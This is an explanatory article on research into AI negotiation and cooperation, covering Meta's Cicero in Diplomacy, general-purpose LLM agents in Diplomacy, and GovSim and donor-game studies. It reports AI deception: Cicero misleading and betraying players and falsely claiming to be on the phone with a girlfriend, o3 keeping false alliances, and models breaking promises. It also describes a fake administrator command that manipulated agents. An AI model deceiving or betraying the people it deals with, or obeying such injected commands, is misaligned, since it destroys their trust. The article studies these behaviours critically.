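# What Meta's Cicero and language-model agent experiments show about AI negotiation skill

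## From Melting Pot to Cicero: how the first agents were built (2021 to 2022)

Research on AI negotiation studies whether software agents can reach agreements, with people or with one another, when their interests only partly overlap. For a long time the famous results in game-playing AI came from chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is little to negotiate about. In 2021 Allan Dafoe and five co-authors published a commentary in *Nature* calling for "cooperative AI". Meta's researchers quote its statement that "real-world relationships almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests" in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by an overlapping group of Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, had already argued at length that machines will raise problems of trust, deception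 and commitment because they will act for particular people and affect others.

A *mixed-motive game* is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set out the vocabulary of bargaining in *PieArena*, for a test built on business-school exercises. Suppose a seller has a standing offer of 60 for a machine, and a buyer could get an equivalent one elsewhere for 100. Those are their *outside options* (also called BATNAs), what each gets if they reach no deal. At a price of 80, each has a *surplus* of 20 beyond the outside option, and the *joint surplus* is 40. *Value claiming* is getting a larger share of the same joint surplus, as the seller does at a price of 90, which gives the seller 30 and the buyer 10. *Value creation*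 is finding terms that increase the joint surplus. If early delivery is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, including it at a price of 90 gives each a surplus of 25, for a joint surplus of 50.

An agent may be good at one part of negotiation and bad at another. Winning, persuading, keeping one's word and making both sides better off are different achievements, and an experiment that measures one may not show whether the agent can do the others.

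### Melting Pot: cooperation without words

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain released Melting Pot, a set of small video-game worlds for agents that learn by trial and error from reward (reinforcement learning). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into two parts. The *substrate* is the physical game: the map, the objects and the rules by which they move. The *background population* is a set of co-players that the researchers trained separately. Agents could practise in a substrate without limit, but only with their own group. They were then tested with the background population and could not learn any further. Co-players are part of an agent's environment, so a policy that works with one set of them may be useless with another. A maker of self-driving cars, for instance, cannot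 know in advance whose cars will share the road.

Melting Pot had 21 substrates and more than 80 tests. In Clean Up, a social dilemma, players earn reward by harvesting berries. The berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it takes time away from harvesting.

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms: A3C, an established general method; V-MPO, a newer one that was strong on single-player tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for multiplayer games. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which agents shared their rewards. V-MPO had the best average score, but its advantage came from competitive games. In mixed-motive games, the three algorithms did about equally well. The prosocial agents mostly scored below the selfish ones. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the game Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly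 better than random play.

These scores count only the tested agents' reward. When Leibo and colleagues measured the co-players' reward instead, co-players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents, so the ranking depends partly on whose reward one counts. The researchers also left language out of Melting Pot, so its agents could not talk. The Concordia contest later added language by using language-model agents.

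### Diplomacy, and the trouble with self-play

Negotiation takes up much of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. On each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack on an occupied region generally succeeds only if it has more support than the defence, and equal support usually results in a standoff. A player therefore makes little progress alone and has to ask a neighbour for support. The neighbour may promise it and then order something different, because agreements aren't binding. Such negotiation is "cheap talk", a phrase DeepMind (2022) used in describing its own Diplomacy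 agents.

Most games end without an outright winner. Under the scoring system Meta's researchers used, each player then gets a share proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The average score is always one seventh, or about 14.3%. Researchers also use a "no-press" version, in which players send no messages and can signal only through their moves.

Programs for chess and Go had become superhuman through *self-play*, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself. In a balanced, purely competitive two-player game, this leads in principle to a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee no longer holds when players need to cooperate. Two allies in Diplomacy must settle which unit attacks and which one supports, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. Either arrangement works if both sides expect it. Copies of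 one agent will settle on an arrangement, but it need not be the one people use.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, below the par of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other, each scoring only about 3 to 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other. Since neither had learned from human games, a clash between human and machine styles can't fully explain the difficulty. Each run had apparently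 arrived at its own conventions.

The pattern held against human opponents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament involving 62 people, with one bot in each game. DORA's average score was 13%. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, which learned through self-play but was penalized for straying from human play, averaged 26% and 27%. A simpler bot, trained to play the best reply to imitated humans, averaged 23%. With standard errors of three to four points, the results show fairly clearly that human data helped, but not which way of using it was best or whether Diplodocus was better than the best people.

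Copying people instead of using self-play has its own weakness. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement of its talking agent, gives an example. Suppose an opponent writes that it is glad the agent has agreed to move out of Paris. In human games such messages mostly follow a real agreement, so a pure imitator may leave Paris even where that is a blunder, because it has learned which moves go with which words but not whether those moves are good.

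Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation of human play with search. They trained an *anchor policy* on human games to predict a player's moves, then searched for better moves while penalizing departures from that policy. In chess and Go, some settings of the search beat the imitation model alone in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves more accurately. For no-press Diplomacy, they applied the same principle in a new algorithm, piKL, which became the core of Cicero's planning.

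### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game of Diplomacy, including conversation, scored more than double the average of its human opponents in an online league. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a planner that worked out moves and a language model that put them into words. The two parts were linked by the *intent*, which was the set of planned moves, for Cicero and its conversation partner, that a given message should express.

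The language model had 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by later standards. The team first trained it on internet text, then on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net, with almost 13 million messages. The input for each message was the conversations so far, the board, recent orders and the rating of the player who wrote the message. During play, the team always set the rating to the top level so that the model would imitate better players.

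To make the model follow intents, the team needed an intent for every message in the training games, but people don't attach their plans to their messages. A player's final orders would be a poor substitute, since the player may have been lying or may have changed plans later in the turn. The team dealt with lying and changes of plan separately.

To keep lies from distorting the labels, Meta's researchers trained a model to predict moves from conversation using only a "truthful" subset of the games. They estimated for each turn how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next one, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To account for changes of plan, they cut off the conversation at the message being labelled and added invented lines in which both sides confirmed their orders. The model then predicted what the two players would do if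 the conversation had ended there, and the researchers used that prediction as the label. On a small hand-labelled test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Training on these labels taught the language model to write messages that fit a given plan. Expert players rated unfiltered messages from 126 game situations. They found 76% of messages consistent with the agent's plan when the model was given only the conversation, 83% when it was also given the game state, and 93% when the intent was added. The raters were members of the research team and had chosen the situations because they were interesting, but they didn't know which version of the model had written each message.

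"Truthful" here describes the training labels, and Cicero could still mislead. In play, its half of the intent was the move it planned at that moment, but it replanned whenever it sent or received a message and played its latest plan at the end of the turn. A message that matched its plan when sent could therefore become false within minutes, which matters for the later charge that Cicero deceived people.

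Cicero chose the partner's half of the intent differently. It listed moves that the partner was reasonably likely to make and that a person might plausibly propose, then picked the one with the highest expected value for itself. The proposed move might well benefit both sides, since the partner was more likely to make a move that helped them.

### The planning rule

The planner began with an anchor policy for each player, which depended on the board and on that player's conversation with Cicero. A friendly reply raised the predicted probability of friendly moves. Cicero relied on the planning step to lower the predicted probability of a promised move if it would badly hurt the position of the player who promised it, and had no separate lie detector during play.

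In piKL each player i seeks the policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible moves, that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the anchor policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the anchor. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each move is under the new policy than under the anchor, averaged over moves using the new policy's probabilities. The result is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the new one relies on moves that people rarely make.

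The algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the value Q(a) of each move a against the others' current policies, gives the move a weight of

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

and scales the weights so that they sum to one. It then blends the result into a running average and repeats. Jacob and colleagues proved that the process converges to an equilibrium, in which every player does as well as possible given the others and the price of leaving the anchor.

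An invented example shows what λ does. An ally can either support Cicero or attack it. The anchor policy, which is based on human games and the conversation so far, gives support a probability of 80% and attack 20%. The ally's expected score is 0.30 if it supports Cicero and 0.40 if it attacks. For simplicity, the example keeps these values fixed.

| λ | Weight of support | Weight of attack | Predicted chance of attack |
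|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 · e^0.3 ≈ 1.08 | 0.2 · e^0.4 ≈ 0.30 | about 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 · e^3 ≈ 16.1 | 0.2 · e^4 ≈ 10.9 | about 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 · e^30 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹² | 0.2 · e^40 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | over 99.9% |

The forecast stays close to the human habit when λ is 1 and is barely affected by it when λ is 0.01. The middle row is a compromise that readers can check against the formula. Attacking with certainty incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.2), or 0.16, which leaves a value of 0.24. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty and has a value of 0.32. The mixture with 40% attack is slightly better, at about 0.33.

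Nobody can know which λ suits a given opponent, so Cicero drew it at random. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it chose from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then scaled the value to the situation on the board. (The table's value of 1 is outside that basic range and is included only to show the anchor's effect.) The forecast thus allowed both for people who would do what the conversation suggested and for people who would take the better move.

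Cicero ran this calculation separately with each of the six other players, because each knew only their own conversations. It then combined the six forecasts, adjusting for the likelihood that other players had coordinated in talks it could not see, and chose its own move. A player that commits to a single move pays a penalty of −λ · log τ(a), so the rule was to pick the move with the highest

value + λ · log τ(a)

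with λ = 0.003. Put Cicero in the ally's position in the example. Support scores 0.30 + 0.003 × log 0.8, or about 0.299. Attack scores 0.40 + 0.003 × log 0.2, or about 0.395. Cicero attacks. With these anchor probabilities, support would win only if attack were less than about 0.004 better, so in choosing Cicero's own move the anchor did little more than break near-ties.

Under this rule, a promise by Cicero to support an ally would affect its choice of move only by raising the anchor probability of support. The rule does not separately penalize breaking the promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner also did not model how a conversation might affect relations with a player over the rest of the game. The values came from self-play without dialogue, because simulating conversations in millions of positions would have taken too much computation. The team kept that training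 close to human play with a version of the rule's penalty for departing from it, so that Cicero would not drift into private conventions as DORA had.

### Filtering the messages

The language model still made mistakes, so the team filtered its messages before other players saw them. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, screened for nonsense. In Cicero's league games, they rejected 53% of the model's messages. Another filter estimated how likely Cicero's planned move was before and after a candidate message, and rejected the message if it markedly lowered that estimate. Simpler checks caught insults, repetitions and talk unrelated to the game.

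A model that writes messages based on its planned moves may reveal to an opponent which territory it is about to attack. To prevent this, Cicero generated eight candidate messages, and one of its filters estimated how the recipient would respond to each and what the planned move would then be worth. If the estimated values of the best and worst candidates differed enough, Cicero dropped the bottom three and picked at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When expert players compared kept messages with dropped ones and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, modestly better than chance.

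The value filter removed candidate messages that would hurt Cicero, such as a frank warning of an attack, whether or not they were true. The filter against contradicting the plan had an opposing effect, favouring messages that fitted what Cicero was about to do, but in tests it caught only 65% of the mismatches. Some errors reached the other players. In one game Meta AI published, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted its own request.

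## What Cicero won, whether it deceived, and whether its talk mattered (2022 to 2025)

Cicero did well despite sending contradictory messages. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered it anonymously in 40 games of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and a game took up to two hours. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Because the scores in each game add up to 100%, the opponents' average depends on Cicero's, so a more useful comparison is 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants, held as part of the league.

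The playing conditions favored Cicero. Players could not see one another's usernames, so a player Cicero had betrayed could not recognize it in the next game. A betrayal could still lose Cicero an ally within the same game, but Meta's researchers acknowledge that its planner did not take this into account. They also suspect that time pressure helped its mistakes pass for human ones, and they expect formats with longer negotiation to be harder.

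Meta did not tell opponents in those games that they faced an AI. The website carried a general notice about AI research, and the team revealed Cicero's part after the study. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had recognized Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

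### The charge of deception

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*, a survey that the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions of its own. The test is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human being.

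Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on a plan to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception, meaning a commitment Cicero never intended to keep.

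They present other cases as plain betrayal. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria in another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to strike first. In the last example, which did not involve moves, an outage took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

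Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators at Meta, defended it as "designed to never intentionally backstab", since its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, but added that "sometimes it changes its mind". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* collects this and other remarks by the team. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, said that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest. His colleague Adam Lerer gave a different reason for abandoning deception, which was that Cicero was not very good at working out how a lie would hurt it later. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, repeated in a December 2022 question session that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie.

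After the *Patterns* paper appeared, Meta replied that it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy (The Washington Times, 2024). That is relevant to whether the behaviour would carry over to other settings, but it does not explain the messages in the transcripts.

### What the design prevented and what it allowed

Meta designed Cicero to avoid statements about the current move that were false when sent. The language model based each message on the move Cicero planned at that moment, and a filter looked for contradictions, though it missed about a third of them in testing. A misleading message that got through could then pass the value filter because it helped Cicero. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's general point that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property".

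The link between Cicero's messages and its own plan also covered only the current turn. For later turns, Bakhtin and colleagues took the intent from a model that imitated people. A promise about next year therefore reflected what a human player might do, and the planner had not computed whether Cicero would do it.

The design allowed Cicero to drop a promise after replanning and did not require it to tell the other player. The abandoned agreement with England and the attack on Russia both fit this description. Lewis's statement can therefore be accurate and still offer little reassurance to an ally, who needs to know what Cicero will order at the end of the turn, when its plan may have changed.

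The value filter made Cicero more likely to stay silent about hostile plans. Such silence is ordinary play in Diplomacy, but it can leave another player with a false belief after Cicero has changed its plan.

These controls did not cover the girlfriend excuse. An intent lists moves on the board, so a statement about Cicero's private life could neither match nor contradict it. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have increased the other player's trust. That is possible, but the language model had learned from messages written by people, who have private lives, and imitation is enough to explain the excuse. Cicero's explanation to Russia was also largely outside these controls. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions.

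The North Sea case is harder to classify. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* raises a technical objection to that argument. Cicero replanned constantly, so each message could have matched its plan at that moment, even if the plan flipped several times. The essay still calls this an absurd defence and concludes that Meta's honesty rule was too loose.

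That conclusion seems right whichever reading is true. But the transcripts contain only messages, so we have to infer the plan behind each one. "Premeditated" is a claim about those plans, and it requires more than Park and colleagues' own definition of deception does. Under that definition, Cicero must have created false beliefs systematically, and a few striking examples cannot establish how often it did so.

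### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran two dozen games totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew in advance that they would face a bot.

The researchers had to convert free conversation into a form they could compare with players' orders. Annotators marked who proposed to do what with which unit in 8,878 utterances from earlier human games, and the team trained a parser on these annotations. If Germany agreed to move a fleet to Sweden, the parser turned the message into that order, and a program counted a broken commitment if the order Germany finally submitted didn't match.

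To detect persuasion, the team also needed to know what each player had planned before anyone spoke. People entered their intended moves at the start of the turn, and the researchers logged Cicero's intent. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
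|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |

On these figures, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one another. But the measure is rough. In an accuracy check, only 51% of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the method missed 29% of the real ones. It could detect broken commitments about specific moves, but not the betrayal of a general alliance. Cicero could also have a low rate per message and still betray players at a few decisive moments, which is what Park and colleagues found. Still, the figures do not fit the claim that Cicero was an expert liar that deceived more than its human opponents did.

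Cicero's human opponents marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. People also admitted telling Cicero 273 lies. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to humans.

### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

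Cicero won 20 of these 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance if all players had been equally good. That makes the result less lopsided than it looks. But Cicero averaged more supply centres than people did when playing as each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria, at 7.9 centres against 1.0, and very small for Italy, at 4.1 against 3.9.

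Cicero did this against people who usually knew which players were bots and seldom took the bots' suggestions. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people nearly twice as often as Cicero did. This suggests that Cicero's main strength was not talking opponents into helpful moves.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also restricted Cicero's messages in 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero. Four copies in each game were silent. The other three could use full language, send only messages about game actions, or send random messages taken from old human games. The best setting, messages about game actions only, was worth an estimated 0.2 additional supply centres, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. No people played in these games, so the experiment cannot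 show what would have happened if Cicero had gone silent in the league.

An older result also suggests that a planner like Cicero's could do as well without talking. Diplodocus, which used a similar planner, had scored about as well against people in games without messages as Cicero did in the league, though the opponents and format differed. Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, told USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it "knows what moves to make", and that it did not react much to what others said.

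An example from Bakhtin and colleagues qualifies May's second point. Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce, then withdraws its fleet if England agrees and attacks if England responds with hostility. Conversation could therefore change Cicero's moves, and the 2024 count would not include an agreement that suited both sides from the start as persuasion. The players also knew they faced a bot, which may have made them less willing to listen than the league players were. Talk may have helped Cicero coordinate, but there is little evidence that Cicero won by out-negotiating people.

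### General-purpose models at the same board

By 2025, LLM agents (large language models that act over many steps, here by sending messages and giving orders) could play full Diplomacy from written instructions, without Cicero's specialized training. Every, a newsletter publisher, set a dozen models against one another. According to its account on ElevenReader, OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking, while Anthropic's Claude models kept choosing peace even when it meant certain defeat. The account presents highlights chosen for readers and doesn't include how often the models behaved this way.

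In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2026), Duffy, Paech and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Their software described the board in text, listed every legal move, and gave the agents three rounds of messages before each set of orders. The model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each model played 20 games, which ended no later than the game year 1925. The scoring rewarded survival, supply centres and early victory.

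The best performers were o3 and Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, and larger models generally did better. France is an easy country to play and the opponents were weak, so the scores rank these 2025 models against one another but don't show how they would do against Cicero or good human players. The scores also depended heavily on instructions. When prompted to attack constantly, Devstral-Small itself won nine of ten games as France, up from three.

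Duffy and colleagues then had the two leaders play without messages. The gap between them grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 in o3's favour. With messages, the other countries rated their relations with o3 as fairly good even when it had a large army. The researchers suggest that these good relations limited o3's gains because it was reluctant to take territory from allies. Kimi-K2 may equally have gained more from talking, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

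To test persuasion, the researchers placed Turkey in a position where every other country considered it an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a given method. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played all the other countries. Lies worked in 11% of cases, more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked in 31%, which reflects a security weakness in a small model more than diplomatic skill.

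*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language models in Diplomacy concentrate on who wins and neglect the dialogue. Duffy and colleagues, however, used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and judge whether the next orders kept them. Over eight games per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, though neither was specially trained to do so. All four models in this test broke roughly 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral, which required them to give up less.

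These rates are far higher than Cicero's 0.76%, but they aren't directly comparable, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, while Duffy and colleagues divided only by promises. GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

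## Language models sharing resources and rewarding generosity (2024 to 2026)

Diplomacy rewards players for taking territory from one another, so breaking a promise may be good play. Researchers have also put LLM agents in games where everyone can do well if each agent takes less or gives something up.

### GovSim: sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same language model live off a shared resource for up to 12 months. It has three settings, which all use the same arithmetic. In the fishery, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. In the pasture, they are shepherds who decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the pollution setting, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1%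 of the water.

At the start of each month, the agents decide privately and simultaneously how much to harvest. The simulation then shows everyone what each agent took, and the agents can talk freely, for instance to agree on a limit for the following month. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the maximum of 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses permanently.

A catch is sustainable if the remaining fish can double back to the number at the start of the month. With a stock of h, the total catch x must satisfy

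2(h − x) ≥ h

so the agents can take at most half the stock. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 each, and an agent that takes 10 tons every month ends the year with 120. Now suppose that all five try to take 12 tons a month.

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Fish left | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

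The lake is empty in the third month, and each agent has caught only 32 tons. The same catch does more damage as the stock shrinks. A catch of 12 tons is slightly above the sustainable 10 tons in the first month, but the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons in the second.

GovSim tests planning as well as restraint, because even a selfish agent has some reason to hold back. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, it gains 10 tons, but the stock falls to 80. If the group then keeps the stock at that level, each agent can take only 8 tons a month, so the first agent loses 22 tons over the remaining 11 months. An agent has more to gain from taking extra fish near the end of the year, or when the others are likely to overfish anyway.

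Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. They recorded how many months the resource lasted and the share of runs that reached month 12, which they called the survival rate.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
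| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Much of the failure seems to have come from poor planning. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest without a group to deal with, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test predicted survival in the full simulation very closely. Discussion made up for some of this weakness. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level. When the researchers removed the discussions, the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22%.

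The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated limit. This lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total by 29 units. But the researchers had calculated the limit, so the prompt gave agents a number they often could not work out for themselves as well as a reason for restraint. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

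A single outsider could also undermine cooperation. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish their habits before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### The donor game: reputation without conversation

GovSim's agents could complain to an overfisher directly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether reputation could sustain cooperation among agents that never talk and never meet twice. This would require *indirect reciprocity*, which means helping those known to have helped others.

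In their version of the donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round the program pairs them at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Every agent alternates between the two roles.

Suppose agents A and B each have 10 units, and A gives 5 to B. The gift is doubled, so A now has 5 units and B has 20, which raises their combined total from 20 to 25. In the next round, B is a donor facing someone new and can keep all 20 or give away half. B will never meet A again, so A can recover only if a different agent rewards its gift. If A's next partner also has 20 units and gives half of them, A receives 20 and ends up with 25. All the agents would stay at 10 units if nobody ever gave anything, while the average after 12 rounds would be 30,720 if every donor gave everything.

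Before deciding how much to give, a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away the last time the recipient was a donor. The donor also sees what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The longer record can help the donor tell whether a recipient that gave little was being stingy or punishing a stingy partner. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one round, cooperation grew less among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and stopped growing among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents.

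Each agent writes its strategy in a sentence before play begins. After the game, the six agents with the most units survive, and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, and modify those strategies to write their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with every agent in a run using the same model, and did five runs per model.

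Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score rose reliably over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o declined very slightly in all five runs. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40% of its units, and one from the tenth generation planned to give 62%. In the GPT-4o examples, the planned opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

Claude's success also depended on how a run began. In the three runs where cooperation took hold, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average. In the two runs where it failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need to start above some threshold of generosity, which fits these numbers, but five runs are too few to establish it.

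In another version, donors could give up some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average scores rose for Claude, changed little for GPT-4o, and fell sharply for Gemini, whose agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters. Claude agents used it in only 0.06% of encounters, so if it helped them, it must have worked mostly as a threat. Given how much the Claude runs varied, chance could also explain part of the gain.

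GPT-4o had the best survival rate in GovSim and the worst results in the donor game. The instructions may partly explain the difference. In the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximize their own units and warned that only the best-performing half would survive. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues wrote instructions meant to encourage neither cooperation nor greed, and their agents could also talk to each other. Neither result shows which models are more willing to cooperate in general.

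### Free-riding and the one-shot dilemma

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggested that training models to reason at length might make them less cooperative. In its experiments, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a *public goods game*. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven belonged to the same group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so each agent did best by giving nothing. But if all gave everything, each would receive 32 tokens instead of keeping 20.

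Agents also chose each round between a plain group and one whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the earlier experiment that the study was modeled on. Three other conventional models averaged about 14 to 15. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Groups of conventional models sustained cooperation mainly with rewards, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished more than they rewarded.

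The paper's subtitle, which says that reasoning models "become free-riders", describes o1-mini better than the other reasoning models. o3-mini gave 9 to 11 tokens at its low and medium reasoning settings and rarely or never free-rode by the researchers' definition. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from single runs. The conventional and reasoning models also differed in ways other than reasoning training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the lower contributions.

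By 2026 the two kinds of model mostly behaved alike in one-shot games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in four social dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight of nine models almost always defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine.

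In the version of this game Tewolde and colleagues used, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does. An agent that defects in a single round with no later consequences correctly maximizes its own score, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner it expected to meet again.

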